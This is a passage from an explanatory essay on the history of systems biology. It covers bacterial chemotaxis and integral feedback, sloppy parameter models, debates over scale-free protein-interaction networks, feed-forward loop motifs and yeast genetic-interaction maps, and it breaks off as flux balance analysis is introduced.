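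Yi, Huang and colleagues (2000), in *Robust perfect adaptation in bacterial chemotaxis through integral feedback control*, recognised this structure in Barkai and Leibler's model. They also argued that any system needs some form of integral control to adapt perfectly and robustly. Systems can adapt in other ways, such as through an incoherent feed-forward loop, which *Transient dynamic phenotypes as criteria for model discrimination* mentions. In such a loop, a signal raises the output by one route and lowers it by another. The two routes generally have to match to cancel, so the loop isn't a clear counterexample to a claim about systems that tolerate changed parameters. Bioengineers have since used integral feedback in their own designs, for example in *A universal biomolecular integral feedback controller for robust perfect adaptation* (Aoki, Lillacci and colleagues, 2019).

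### Testing it in living bacteria

Barkai and Leibler first tested robustness on a computer, using a fuller model with several methylation sites, nine rate constants and three protein concentrations. They changed all the parameters at random by a factor of two. More than 80 per cent of the altered systems still came within 15 per cent of perfect adaptation. Adaptation time varied a great deal, however, so they concluded that particular properties of a network are robust, not the network as a whole.

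In 1999 Uri Alon and Michael Surette, working with Barkai and Leibler, tried the same thing on real *E. coli*. They replaced the gene for CheR with a copy whose expression they could raise or lower with a chemical. Then they added aspartate, filmed the swimming cells and counted the tumbles.

As CheR rose from about 0.4 to 6 times its normal amount, the adaptation time fell from 23 minutes to about one, and the baseline tumbling rate roughly tripled. The fuller model had predicted both trends. The cells returned to their own baseline throughout, within measurement error, even at about 50 times the normal amount. The tumbling rate had levelled off by that point, so a small failure to adapt might have been hard to see. Changing the other proteins gave similar results. Precision in the table is the baseline tumbling rate without aspartate divided by the rate after adapting to it, so 1 means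 perfect adaptation.

| Protein changed | Amount, compared with normal | Tumbles per second | Adaptation time (minutes) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.44 | 10 | 0.98 ± 0.05 |
| CheB | 0.4 | 0.66 | 7 | 0.98 ± 0.12 |
| CheB | 12 | 0.14 | 15 | 1.09 ± 0.11 |
| CheY | 0.2 | 0.24 | 11 | 1.04 ± 0.08 |
| CheZ, which removes phosphate from CheY | 0 | 1.6 | 10 | 1.10 ± 0.14 |
| Six proteins together | 5 | 0.30 | 3 | 1.04 ± 0.07 |

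The error margins could hide deviations of about 10 per cent, but the contrast with the other two columns is clear. This contrast would have been hard to find with knockouts alone. Bacteria without any CheR do not tumble or adapt, so a knockout shows that the protein is essential, but not that adaptation barely depends on how much of it there is.

The team also showed that bacteria can adapt without an obvious feedback loop in the pathway diagram, in which CheA speeds up CheB by attaching phosphate to it. Many biologists had credited that loop with adaptation, but bacteria with a version of CheB that cannot take part in it still adapted, with a precision of 0.90 ± 0.13. In the model, the feedback that matters comes from CheB's preference for active receptors.

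*E. coli* is a simple case, though. Hamadeh, Roberts and colleagues (2011), in *Feedback Control Architecture and the Bacterial Chemotaxis Network*, note that most bacteria have several versions of these proteins and more complicated pathways. Dufour, Fu and colleagues (2014), in *Limits of Feedback Control in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, point out that how well a bacterium finds food depends not only on a return to baseline but also on properties such as the speed of adaptation, whose effects were still unclear.

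### Wiring and parameter values in the fly embryo

A larger model suggested that wiring could matter more than parameter values in animals too. A network of genes in the fly embryo marks out the front and back of each body segment. Von Dassow, Meir and colleagues (2000), in *The segment polarity network is a robust developmental module*, modelled this network with 136 coupled equations and 48 parameters, such as the half-lives of molecules and how tightly they bind. They did not know the true parameter values, so they drew values at random from ranges that typically spanned a factor of a thousand, and checked whether the model produced the right pattern of three genes.

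About one random set in 200 did, which is a high rate for 48 parameters. If each parameter independently had an even chance of being acceptable, only one set in 2^48, or about 280 trillion, would work. A rate of one in 200 corresponds to a chance of almost 90 per cent for each parameter, since 0.895^48 ≈ 1/200.

The model was more sensitive to its wiring than to its parameter values. According to *Simulated fly segmentation* (2000), a news item in *Genome Biology*, the first version failed, and the researchers had to add interactions supported by only sketchy evidence. This supports the idea that wiring matters, but it weakens the model as evidence about flies, because the researchers chose the extra links partly to make the model work.

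Much of the robustness comes from positive feedback, in which a gene's product increases its own production. Such a loop can have two stable states, on and off, and it stays in whichever it reaches. *Book Review*, an essay on Alon's textbook of systems biology, describes these loops as memory that keeps a developing cell committed to one type. Such a switch tolerates loosely constrained parameters because the signal only has to be on the correct side of a threshold.

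Wiring does not always explain so much. *Half dozen of one, six billion of the other* (2015) recounts an experiment from the 1990s in which Adrian Thompson evolved an electronic circuit on a reprogrammable chip. He started from random configurations and selected for the ability to tell two tones apart. After about 4,100 generations, a circuit drawn from only 100 elements distinguished them very well. The circuit was exploiting physical effects that no wiring diagram shows. When Thompson held the output of individual elements constant, much like a knockout, he found five that affected performance, one of them strongly, although they had no connection to the rest of the circuit. The same circuit also performed worse when he moved it to another part of the chip.

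The 2015 essay takes this as a warning that evolved systems, including animal cells, may not divide into circuits that people can understand. *Book Review* argues instead that only a few designs can achieve something like robust adaptation, so biologists can expect to find and recognise them. A difference between the two cases may reconcile these views. As far as the account shows, Thompson's selection did not reward circuits for working elsewhere on the chip, whereas bacteria have to cope with varying protein levels in every generation. Wiring is probably a better guide to functions that have had to survive such variation than to functions in general.

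### Sloppy models

The fly model also raises the practical question of whether biologists can make quantitative predictions when most parameters are unknown and a wide range of values works. Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues (2007) argued in *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* that biologists often can, if they fit the model to the behaviour of the whole system.

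To fit a model, a researcher adjusts its parameters θ until its outputs y(θ) match the measurements d. A cost function sums the squared mismatches, each divided by the uncertainty σ of that measurement:

C(θ) = ½ Σ [(yᵢ(θ) − dᵢ)/σᵢ]²

The cost is lowest at the best fit. How steeply it rises from there depends on the direction in which the parameters move, and the Hessian matrix describes this. Its entries are the second derivatives of the cost:

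H_jk = ∂²C / ∂(ln θ_j) ∂(ln θ_k)

Because the parameters are expressed as logarithms, H describes the effects of proportional changes, so reaction rates can be compared with concentrations. Each eigenvector of H is a combination of parameters, and moving a distance x along it raises the cost by about ½λx², where λ is its eigenvalue. Combinations with large eigenvalues are called "stiff" because the data constrain them tightly. Those with small eigenvalues are "sloppy" and can change a great deal without making the fit much worse.

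The chemotaxis equations make a convenient example with two parameters. Suppose that a researcher measures the baseline V_R/V_B to within 1 per cent, but the adaptation time, which is proportional to 1/V_B, only to within a factor of about 2.7. That is an error of 1 in its natural logarithm. If x and y are the changes in ln V_R and ln V_B from the best fit, then

C = ½ [(x − y)²/0.01² + y²]

| H | ln V_R | ln V_B |
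|---|---|---|
| ln V_R | 10,000 | −10,000 |
| ln V_B | −10,000 | 10,001 |

The eigenvalues are about 20,000 for the stiff direction, which changes the ratio of the two parameters, and 0.5 for the sloppy direction, which raises or lowers both together. The distance the parameters can move for a given loss of fit is proportional to 1/√λ, so they can move 200 times as far in the sloppy direction. The 95 per cent range for V_R alone spans a factor of about 55. Yet the researcher can predict to within 1 per cent what the baseline will be if V_R doubles, because the baseline depends only on the ratio.

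Measuring the two parameters separately would help this prediction less than the fit does. If the researcher knew each to within 25 per cent, the error in their ratio would be about 35 per cent. The fit leaves both parameters almost unknown, but their errors cancel in the ratio.

Gutenkunst and colleagues computed the Hessian for 17 published models of systems such as the cell cycle, daily rhythms and metabolism, with between about ten and more than 200 parameters. In place of real measurements they used each model's own behaviour at its published parameter values. In every model the eigenvalues spread roughly evenly over many orders of magnitude, and in all but one the largest was more than a million times the smallest. There was no natural gap at which to separate important combinations from unimportant ones, and most combinations mixed many parameters. (Trained neural networks are also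 far more sensitive to some combinations of weights than to others.)

One of the 17 was an earlier model of how rat cells respond to growth factors, with 48 parameters fitted to only 68 data points from 14 experiments. The 95 per cent range for every parameter spanned more than a factor of 50, but the model still made usefully tight predictions, and experiments confirmed some of them. One prediction was how active ERK, a signalling protein, would be after one branch of the pathway was blocked. To predict this equally well by measuring parameters separately, biologists would have had to measure all 24 relevant parameters to within 25 per cent. A rough guess at any one of about 18 of them would have ruined the prediction.

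A tight prediction can still be wrong if the model's wiring is wrong. Gutenkunst and colleagues acknowledge that an incorrect model can fit the data well, for instance when one pathway with adjusted parameters reproduces the combined effect of two real ones. The model would then mislead a researcher who blocked only one of the two. A parameter combination that is sloppy for one question can also largely determine the answer to another. In the chemotaxis example, the data constrain the baseline tightly but leave the adaptation time very uncertain.

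Sloppiness also depends on which experiments biologists do. According to the 2007 paper, experiments designed to isolate each parameter would not produce sloppiness. In 2010, Joshua Apgar, Bruce Tidor and colleagues calculated that a small set of well-chosen experiments could in principle determine all 48 parameters of the growth-factor model. "Universal" is therefore too strong a word if it means that cells' parameters cannot be known. The finding holds for data that record how the whole system changes over time, which is the kind most laboratories have.

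### Where robustness comes from

Daniels, Chen and colleagues (2008), in *Sloppiness, robustness and evolvability in systems biology*, used this result to reinterpret the fly model. Its behaviour depends on perhaps four or five combinations of parameters. If five matter and each has a 35 per cent chance of being acceptable, about one parameter set in 190 will work (0.35^5). On this account, evolution need not have selected the network for robustness, because networks of chemical reactions tend to be insensitive to most of their parameters.

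They give a similar explanation for the daily clock of cyanobacteria. Three of its proteins keep a 24-hour rhythm in a test tube at temperatures from 25 to 35 °C, although a 10 °C rise should roughly double the speed of some reactions. In a model of part of this clock with 36 parameters, each temperature constrains only a few combinations of parameters, which leaves many parameter sets that work at all the temperatures.

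This insensitivity to how fast parts work does little to explain how a cell survives losing a part altogether. Biologists usually explain such survival by redundancy, degeneracy or feedback. In 2001, Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally argued that biologists had too often used "redundancy" to describe degeneracy, which the two considered ubiquitous in living things. The difference affects which experiment a researcher should try next.

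| Source of robustness | What keeps the function going | Example | How to expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | another copy of the part | the two yeast genes for the sterol enzyme | disable both copies |
| Degeneracy | a structurally different part with the same output | yeast's two sensors for osmotic stress | disable both, or find conditions in which only one works |
| Feedback | the remaining parts change their activity | methylation in chemotaxis | measure the parts that adjust, or disable the controller and disturb the system |

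A search for similar genes will often find redundant genes but usually miss degenerate ones. Feedback can leave no trace in the output. In the numerical example, the number of active receptors is 1,000 both before and long after the attractant arrives, so the change is visible only in the number of methylated receptors, which rises from 2,000 to 5,000. Interpretability researchers face the same choice of explanations for self-repair, in which the rest of a language model compensates for an ablated part.

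Real cases often mix the three. The related mouse genes *MyoD* and *Myf-5* back each other up partly through feedback, since losing *MyoD* makes *Myf-5* more active. *Half dozen of one* describes a messier case in the worm *C. elegans*. Worms still develop a rough gut without the gene *elt-2*, which biologists had thought was the master switch for forming it. Removing a related gene, *elt-7*, as well does much more damage, but some well-formed gut cells remain. The two genes therefore only partly back each other up, and something else must support the surviving cells.

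### Robust to some disturbances, fragile to others

John Doyle, a control theorist and one of Yi's co-authors, and Hiroaki Kitano both argued in the early 2000s that systems which withstand common disturbances tend to be fragile to rare ones. A claim this broad is hard to refute, because any system will break under a severe enough disturbance. It is more interesting when the mechanism that protects the system also creates its weakness. Hendrik Bode proved in the 1940s that this happens in many feedback controllers, which must amplify disturbances at some frequencies if they damp them at others. Biologists have no such general theorem for cells, so they have to argue case by case.

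Chemotaxis is one such case. The baseline can drift in the 1997 model, but Kollmann, Løvdok and colleagues pointed out in *Design principles of a bacterial signalling network* (2005) that a real bacterium can tolerate only a little drift. Its motors respond properly only if the amount of phosphorylated CheY stays within about a third of its best value. Outside that range, the cell tumbles or swims straight nearly all the time, however precisely it adapts.

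Kollmann and colleagues measured how protein levels vary among genetically identical bacteria. *E. coli* makes most of its chemotaxis proteins from shared strands of RNA, so their amounts largely rise and fall together. When the team raised all of them at once, to up to 6.6 times the normal level, the bacteria steered about as well as before. The extra CheA adds more phosphate to CheY, but the extra CheZ removes more, so the two effects roughly cancel.

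The cancellation depends on the proteins changing together. In simulations, the same network tolerated only a moderate increase in independent variation, such as a shortage of CheZ alone. It also failed when all the levels fell well below normal, because too little CheY was left to drive the motors. The phosphate loop through CheB, which the bacteria in the 1999 experiment did not need, seems to help here by partly correcting errors in the baseline.

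*Book Review* takes another example from Alon's textbook, the control of blood sugar. Beta cells in the pancreas make insulin, which causes other tissues to take up sugar. When sugar stays too high the beta cells slowly multiply, and when it stays too low they slowly die off, so their number reflects the sum of past errors in sugar level, much as methylation does for errors in bacteria. The weakness of this arrangement is that a mutant beta cell that wrongly senses high sugar would keep multiplying and could take over the tissue.

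Beta cells defend against this by dying when they sense very high sugar, which eliminates most such mutants. But if blood sugar really is very high, healthy beta cells die too. Insulin then falls, sugar rises further, and more beta cells die. In Alon's account, this runaway loop is type 2 diabetes.

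## 1999 to 2016: network maps, hubs and motifs

The models of chemotaxis and of the fly embryo began from wiring diagrams that biologists had spent decades working out. Nobody had such a diagram for most of the cell. Around 2000, biologists started to map thousands of genes or proteins at once, and some hoped that the shape of these networks would explain how cells behave even where the reaction rates were unknown.

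A network here is a set of nodes joined by links. In a protein-interaction map, the nodes are proteins, and a link joins two proteins that bind to each other. In a gene-regulation map, the nodes are genes. Some genes make transcription factors, which are proteins that switch genes on or off, and an arrow runs from each of these genes to every gene its factor controls.

### Making the maps

Most protein links came from two methods. In the yeast two-hybrid test, researchers split a transcription factor in half and fuse one half to a "bait" protein and the other to a "prey" protein. If bait and prey bind, they bring the halves together, and the factor switches on a gene that the yeast needs to grow. In affinity purification, researchers attach a tag to the bait, pull it out of broken cells along with any proteins stuck to it, and identify those proteins with a mass spectrometer.

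Two-hybrid tests detect pairs of proteins, while purification detects groups. If a bait protein brings four other proteins with it, researchers can record four links, from the bait to each of the others, or all ten possible links among the five. Either convention can introduce false links, as Blumenthal, Lucchetta and colleagues (2024) note in *Emergence of power law distributions in protein-protein interaction networks through study bias*. The methods also favour different proteins. According to *Correcting for the study bias associated with protein–protein interaction measurements reveals differences*, two-hybrid tests tend to find pairs located in the cell's nucleus, while purification tends to find abundant proteins.

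The first large yeast maps, from 2000 to 2002, agreed poorly. In 2002 Christian von Mering, Peer Bork and colleagues compared about 80,000 yeast interactions measured or predicted in large-scale studies, and found that only about 2,400 were supported by more than one method. Such disagreement could mean that the maps contained false links or that each covered a different part of the real network, and both seem to have been true. Blumenthal and colleagues cite false-positive estimates of 10 to 40 per cent for such experiments, and as high as 80 per cent. In 2008 Haiyuan Yu, Marc Vidal and colleagues estimated that yeast has about 18,000 direct protein interactions. The three large two-hybrid maps together contained about 2,900, roughly a sixth.

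For gene regulation in *E. coli*, biologists could collect links between transcription factors and genes from decades of published experiments. In yeast they used a faster method, which glues transcription factors to the DNA they are touching, breaks up the DNA and identifies the pieces attached to each factor. Tong Ihn Lee, Richard Young and colleagues did this for 106 factors in 2002 and reported nearly 4,000 links. They estimated that 6 to 10 per cent of these were false and that their strict threshold had excluded about a third of the real ones. Even a real link shows only that a factor binds near a gene, which it can do without changing the gene's activity.

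### Hubs and the scale-free claim

The number of links a node has is its degree, k. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported that in three very different networks the share of nodes with degree k followed a power law:

P(k) ~ k^−γ

If γ is 2.5, nodes with 20 links are about 5.7 times rarer than nodes with 10, and the same ratio holds between nodes with 200 links and nodes with 100. Physicists call such networks scale-free because no number of links is typical. Most nodes have few links, and a handful, the hubs, have very many. If links were placed at random with an average of three per node, a network of several thousand nodes would almost never contain a node with 20.

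Barabási and Albert attributed the pattern to growth in which new nodes are more likely to attach to well-connected ones, as Holme (2019) recounts in *Rare and everywhere*. Gene duplication could plausibly have the same effect in cells. When a mutation duplicates a gene, the copy's protein at first binds the same partners as the original, so each partner gains a link. A protein with many partners is more likely to have a partner whose gene is duplicated, so hubs gain links faster.

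Jeong, Mason and colleagues (2001), in *Lethality and centrality in protein networks*, applied the idea to a map of 1,870 yeast proteins with 2,240 links. The distribution of links per protein followed a power law up to about 20 links and fell off faster after that. They then compared each protein's number of links with the effect of deleting its gene. About 21 per cent of proteins with five links or fewer were essential, compared with about 62 per cent of those with more than 15, though the latter group contained only about a dozen proteins.

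They also simulated deleting proteins from the network. Removing random proteins hardly changed its shape, but removing the best-connected ones quickly lengthened the paths between the rest. This suggested a new reason why yeast survives most knockouts, besides duplicate genes and backup routes: most proteins are on the periphery of the network, and only the hubs hold it together.

### Why are hubs essential?

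Later maps mostly confirmed that hubs are more often essential, but not the earlier explanation for it. *Why Do Hubs Tend to Be Essential in Protein Networks?* (He and Zhang, 2006) proposed that the network's shape is irrelevant, and that hubs are more often essential only because having more links gives them more chances of having one the cell cannot live without. If 3 per cent of links, scattered at random, are of this kind, a protein with five links has a 14 per cent chance of having at least one (1 − 0.97^5), and a protein with 20 links has a 46 per cent chance.

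Zotenko, Mestre and colleagues (2008), in *Why Do Hubs in the Yeast Protein Interaction Network Tend To Be Essential*, tested both explanations on six yeast maps. If hubs were essential because they hold the network together, removing essential proteins should break it up more than removing non-essential proteins with the same degrees. The difference was small or absent in every map. Once degree was taken into account, measures of how many routes pass through a protein also did not help predict whether it was essential.

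The He and Zhang model failed a different test. It implies that if two proteins do not bind each other, whether one is essential should not depend on whether the other is, even if they share partners. In one map, 1,849 such pairs had at least three partners in common. The model predicted that about 940 of these pairs would be both essential or both non-essential, but the actual number was 1,135.

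Zotenko and colleagues concluded that essential proteins cluster in densely connected groups that share a function. The largest groups included proteins that build ribosomes, which make the cell's proteins. A ribosome-building protein has many links because its group is large and densely connected, and it is essential because the cell can't live without ribosomes. Hubs outside these groups were far less often essential.

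| Yeast map | Essential, among hubs in essential groups | Essential, among other hubs | Other hubs, after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from small studies | 80% | 32% | 48% |
| Affinity purification | 76% | 24% | 40% |
| Two-hybrid | 85% | 13% | 25% |

The first column of percentages is partly circular, because the researchers picked the groups for being rich in essential proteins. To check for this, they reassigned the label "essential" at random among proteins of the same degree and picked the groups again, with the results shown in the last column. The remaining hubs were essential much more often than in the real data, so the selection procedure alone can't explain the result. Song and Singh (2013), in *From Hub Proteins to Hub Modules*, also found that being essential is largely a property of the group. *Exploiting gene deletion fitness effects in yeast to understand the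 modular architecture* found that proteins in many complexes were essential no more often than proteins in few.

The correlation is weak in the two-hybrid map, although Jeong and colleagues had drawn their links mostly from two-hybrid tests. One possible reason is that biologists study essential proteins more and so find more of their partners. That would strengthen the correlation in maps compiled from small studies but not in a systematic screen.

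### Are the networks scale-free at all?

Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested whether the power law held in 928 networks of many kinds. They fitted a power law to each network's high-degree nodes, checked whether the fit was statistically plausible, and compared it with four other curves. Only 4 per cent of the networks met their strictest standard, and 49 per cent showed no evidence of being scale-free. A log-normal curve, which also allows for hubs, fitted at least as well in 88 per cent of the networks.

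Among the biological networks, 63 per cent showed no evidence of scale-free structure, but this figure is a poor guide to protein maps because it includes many networks describing how fungi and slime moulds spread through space. These made up over a quarter of the whole collection, and none were scale-free. About half of the collection was biological, so without the fungi and slime moulds, only roughly a fifth of the biological networks would have shown no evidence of scale-free structure. Even so, few of the remaining biological networks met the strictest standard, and those that did were mainly metabolic.

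Physicists replied that the test was too strict. Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018), in *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, compared it to expecting Newton's laws to hold exactly in a world with friction. They allowed a correction factor ℓ(k) that changes very slowly at high degrees:

P(k) = ℓ(k) · k^−γ

Voitalov and colleagues found that 49 per cent of the undirected networks they examined had power-law degrees under this definition. But the definition concerns what happens as k grows without limit, and no real network has nodes of unlimited degree. They explain that no statistical test on finite data can therefore show whether a network meets it. Instead, they checked whether several estimates of γ agreed, using a cut-off they call arbitrary.

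Serafino, Cimini and colleagues (2019) gave a reply that is easier to test in *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects*. A finite network limits how high degrees can go, so even a scale-free network's degree distribution should bend downwards, and the bend should move predictably with the number of nodes. They drew random samples containing a quarter, half and three quarters of each network's nodes and checked whether a single rescaling made all the curves coincide. Protein-interaction networks generally passed, while transport and many social networks did not.

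These replies concern the maps, which may differ from the cells they describe. Blumenthal and colleagues merged 41,862 studies of human proteins into one map with 471,693 links, and the number of links per protein fitted a power law. Most of the larger single studies did not fit one. When the researchers merged 300 randomly chosen studies that did not fit a power law, the merged map fitted one 83 per cent of the time. The number of times biologists had used each protein as bait also followed a power law, because they focus mostly on a few proteins, such as those involved in cancer.

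One simulation modeled a cell in which no proteins bind. A test wrongly reports binding in one of every 1,700 pairs, so a bait protein tested once against 16,777 proteins picks up about ten false partners, and one tested 50 times picks up nearly 500. When the simulation used the real record of how often each protein had served as bait, the resulting map followed a power law, although every link in it was false.

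They also simulated more realistic cells. Once the share of non-binding pairs that a test wrongly reported as binding passed a threshold somewhere between 0.6 and 2.5 per cent, the finished maps no longer showed whether the underlying network followed a power law. Blumenthal and colleagues argue that the published estimates of 10 to 40 per cent are far above this level, but those estimates probably measure the share of reported links that are false. If a test wrongly reported 10 per cent of non-binding pairs, each bait would have some 1,700 false partners, yet the average protein in the merged map has only 53 links in total. On that reading, the error rate per pair is much lower, so the simulation does not show that real maps have passed the threshold.

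*Dynamics of the discovery process of protein-protein interactions from low content studies* offers some evidence on the other side. It found the same bias towards popular proteins, but its model could reproduce the growth of the best-connected ones only if the underlying network was scale-free too. Some proteins probably do have many more partners than others, but the maps can't establish the exact distribution. They can also mislead biologists about which proteins are the hubs. Blumenthal and colleagues found many cancer-related proteins among the hubs of the uncorrected map. When they counted only the links that proteins gained as prey, proteins that help others to fold were strongly over-represented among the top hubs. These may be real hubs, since most human proteins need such help.

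### Motifs and the feed-forward loop

Uri Alon's group, which had tested the chemotaxis model, looked for much smaller patterns. In 2002 Shai Shen-Orr, Ron Milo and colleagues represented gene regulation in *E. coli* as a network with 424 nodes and 519 arrows, and counted how often each possible three-node pattern appeared. One of these patterns is the feed-forward loop, in which X controls Z both directly and through Y.

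A network with a few very busy regulators will contain many feed-forward loops by chance, so the group compared the real network with randomised ones. A computer makes these by repeatedly picking two arrows, A → B and C → D, and swapping their ends to give A → D and C → B. After many swaps the wiring is scrambled, but every gene still has as many incoming and outgoing arrows as before. The real network had 40 feed-forward loops and the randomised ones had 7 ± 3, a gap of about ten standard deviations. A pattern that is much more common in the real network than in the randomised ones is called a network motif. Milo and colleagues also found the feed-forward loop to be a motif among yeast genes and in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*.

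They suspected that common patterns were common because they did something useful. Suppose that X and Y both activate Z, and that Z needs both, which engineers call an AND gate. When a signal switches X on, the cell starts to make Y, whose level rises as

Y(t) = Y_max · (1 − e^(−αt))

where α is the rate at which Y breaks down or becomes diluted. Z starts only when Y reaches a threshold K, after a delay of

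T = (1/α) · ln[1/(1 − K/Y_max)]

If Y has a half-life of 20 minutes and K is half of Y_max, then T is 20 minutes. When the signal stops, X switches off and Z stops at once, because Z needs both X and Y. If Z needs only X or Y (an OR gate), it starts at once when the signal arrives, but continues after the signal stops until Y falls below the threshold.

| Signal lasts | Highest level of Y | Z is made, with an AND gate | Z is made, with an OR gate |
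|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 29% of maximum | never | from 0 to 10 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 88% of maximum | from 20 to 60 minutes | from 0 to 76 minutes |

With an AND gate, the loop doesn't respond to brief signals. This could keep a cell from using a lot of energy to make an enzyme it doesn't need. With an OR gate, the loop keeps responding when the signal is briefly interrupted.

In 2003 Shmoolik Mangan, Alon Zaslaver and Uri Alon tested the AND version of the feed-forward loop on the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose, making the bacteria glow when these genes were active. When the signal for X appeared, the genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose-digesting genes, which X controls without a feed-forward loop. When the signal disappeared, they switched off without such a delay. The experiment used lasting changes in the signal, so it showed the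 delay directly, while the filtering of brief signals is an inference from that delay.

In 2004 Yael Artzy-Randrup and colleagues questioned the comparison with randomised networks, pointing out that neurons mostly connect to their neighbours. If A is near B and B is near C, then A is probably near C, so triangles will be common even if they do nothing. Randomising the network by swapping arrows ignores distance, which makes those triangles look surprising. Gene networks raise a similar problem. In simulations that Brigandt, Green and O'Malley describe in *Systems Biology and Mechanistic Explanation*, feed-forward loops arise as a by-product of the way genomes duplicate and lose genes. A motif may be common for reasons other than its usefulness, so researchers need to choose randomised networks that share the features they want to rule out as explanations.

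A second objection is that a motif's wiring does not determine its behaviour. The same three arrows can filter out either brief signals or brief interruptions, depending on how the gate combines its inputs. Each arrow can either activate or repress, which gives eight versions of the loop, and some of them produce a short pulse. In 2006 Piers Ingram, Michael Stumpf and Jaroslav Stark simulated another motif, in which two genes each control the same two others, and found that it had no characteristic behaviour. Its behaviour depended on the parameters and on how the inputs combined.

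A motif also behaves as calculated only if the rest of the cell does not interfere with it, which is more likely if evolution has favoured modular cells. Green, Şerban and colleagues, in *Network Analyses in Systems Biology*, regard the arabinose experiment as evidence that this condition can hold in *E. coli*, but report doubts about more complex organisms. They defend the search for motifs as a way to find candidates, even if the statistical comparison is flawed, provided that biologists then study the details that the network leaves out. The arabinose work followed this approach, using the motif count to decide where to look and then a gate, a threshold and a half-life to make the prediction.

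### Double knockouts on a large scale

Protein maps show which proteins bind to each other, but not whether one can compensate for the loss of another. To find that out, geneticists needed the millions of double knockouts, strains missing two genes, that had been out of reach in the 1990s. From 2001, Charles Boone's group in Toronto used robots to cross a yeast strain missing one gene with many strains that were each missing a different gene. The first strain's deletion was marked with resistance to one drug, and the other strains' deletions were marked with resistance to a second. Only offspring with both deletions survived both drugs, and the size of their colonies showed how well they grew.

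A genetic interaction is a double knockout whose effect differs from what the two single knockouts predict. Let f be a mutant's growth as a fraction of normal. If two deletions act independently, each should reduce growth by its usual proportion, so the prediction is the product of the two. The score is the difference:

ε = f_ab − f_a · f_b

If one mutant grows at 80 per cent of the normal rate and the other at 70 per cent, the double mutant is predicted to grow at 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the normal rate.

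| Measured growth of the double mutant | ε | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | 0 | the genes act independently |
| 0.20 | −0.36 | each gene partly covers for the loss of the other |
| 0.70 | +0.14 | the genes belong to one chain, and a second break does no further harm |

The two yeast genes for the sterol enzyme give the most negative score. Each single mutant grows normally and the double mutant dies, so ε = 0 − 1 × 1 = −1. Srb and Horowitz's arginine mutants would be uninformative without added nutrients, because neither single mutant would grow and the double mutant's predicted and measured growth would both be zero.

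Geneticists solved this problem for essential genes by using weakened versions that still allow some growth. But the sign of the score then becomes harder to interpret. Two weakened parts of the same essential chain can make each other's effects worse, which gives a negative score even though neither part is a backup for the other.

In 2010 Michael Costanzo, Boone and colleagues published interaction scores for 5.4 million gene pairs, covering about three quarters of yeast's genes. About 170,000 pairs, or 3 per cent, interacted. In 2016 they used more than 23 million double mutants to extend the map to about 90 per cent of the genes, and found about 550,000 negative and 350,000 positive interactions. Most pairs of genes therefore behave independently, at least as measured by growth in a laboratory dish.

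A gene's whole list of scores is much better evidence of what it does than any single score. If two genes belong to the same pathway, losing either one leaves the cell dependent on the same backups, so the two should interact with the same partners. Costanzo and colleagues placed genes with similar lists close together on a map. The resulting clusters matched known protein complexes and pathways, which in turn grouped into broader processes, such as DNA repair, and then into compartments of the cell. The researchers had not given the computer any of these groupings. In 2010 they used the map to predict that three little-studied genes help deliver an amino-acid transporter within the cell, and further experiments supported the prediction.

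The recovery was uneven. Negative interactions often linked genes with related functions, but many positive ones reflected general effects, such as slower cell division or problems disposing of damaged proteins. A gene with few interactions has too short a list to compare. A gene's cluster suggests which process it takes part in, but not which reaction it carries out.

Essential genes were hubs in this map too, with about five times as many interactions as nonessential genes. The robots tested nearly every pair, so biologists' preference for studying certain genes cannot explain the difference. But the links in this map are of a different kind. They show that a cell with one weakened essential gene tolerates further damage badly, which can happen even if the gene's protein binds few others.

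### Can a network's shape explain anything?

Philosophers of biology disagree about what this work explains. On the usual account, biologists explain a behaviour by describing a mechanism, meaning the parts involved, what each does and how they are organised. In 2010 Philippe Huneman argued that some explanations, which he called topological, need only the organisation. For example, a scale-free network will survive the loss of most nodes, whatever its nodes represent. Brigandt and colleagues accept that topological explanations differ from mechanistic ones, because they neither list activities nor follow them from start to finish.

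They make a similar argument for design principles, using the integral feedback that lets a bacterium return to its baseline. A mechanistic account explains how the receptors and enzymes of *E. coli* produce this return. Yi and colleagues' theorem instead explains why systems with quite different parts share the same arrangement, because no other arrangement achieves perfect and robust adaptation, at least in linear systems. More detail about the enzyme CheB would not improve that explanation. Green and colleagues take a middle position, treating the study of single motifs as close to ordinary mechanistic work and the study of whole networks as a larger departure from it.

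In *Mechanistic Explanation in Systems Biology*, Matthiessen sees no need for a separate kind of explanation. On this view, a network graph is a sketch of a mechanism, which biologists fill in and correct through experiments. A thermostat can also use integral feedback, so if that principle were the whole explanation, it would explain the thermostat and the bacterium in the same way. Matthiessen also finds the reasoning circular on its own: the bacterium must contain integral feedback because it adapts, and it adapts because it contains integral feedback. The principle has a more modest use in ruling out candidate mechanisms.

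Matthiessen's best example is the bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*, which adapts as *E. coli* does but has three adaptation systems instead of one. Removing any two of them severely impairs its movement, and the shared principle does not explain why it needs three.

The two sides are partly answering different questions: why unrelated systems look alike, which requires the general principle, and how *B. subtilis* adapts, which requires knowing the parts. But the history of hubs supports Matthiessen on one point. Mathematically, a scale-free graph stays connected when it loses random nodes. This explains why yeast survives most gene deletions only if yeast dies when its network becomes disconnected, and Zotenko and colleagues found no sign of that. A graph of a cell's proteins, like a graph of a language model's features, doesn't show what the links do or which of them are active at the same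 time. Integral feedback is a stronger case because its equations specify how the parts act on one another, and experimenters could change the amounts of those parts and check the result.

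## 2000 to 2017: predicting traits without tracing every pathway

A wiring map did not show how fast a cell would grow or whether it would survive losing a gene, and many biologists wanted to predict such traits without first measuring every reaction. A phenotype-level model predicts a trait, or the behaviour of a whole system, without tracing every molecular step. From about 2000, biologists used these models to predict how bacteria grow, and human geneticists later used them for height and disease. Drug developers had long worked in a similar way, testing compounds on cells or animals with no theory of how the compounds acted. One group took the opposite approach and simulated every known process in a bacterium to see whether the simulation would reproduce the bacterium's traits.

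### Growth as an optimisation problem

Flux balance analysis predicts how fast a cell can grow from a list of its metabolic reactions and the food available. A reaction's flux is the rate at which material passes through it. The standard introduction, *What is flux balance analysis?* (Orth, Thiele and Palsson, 2010), states the problem like this:

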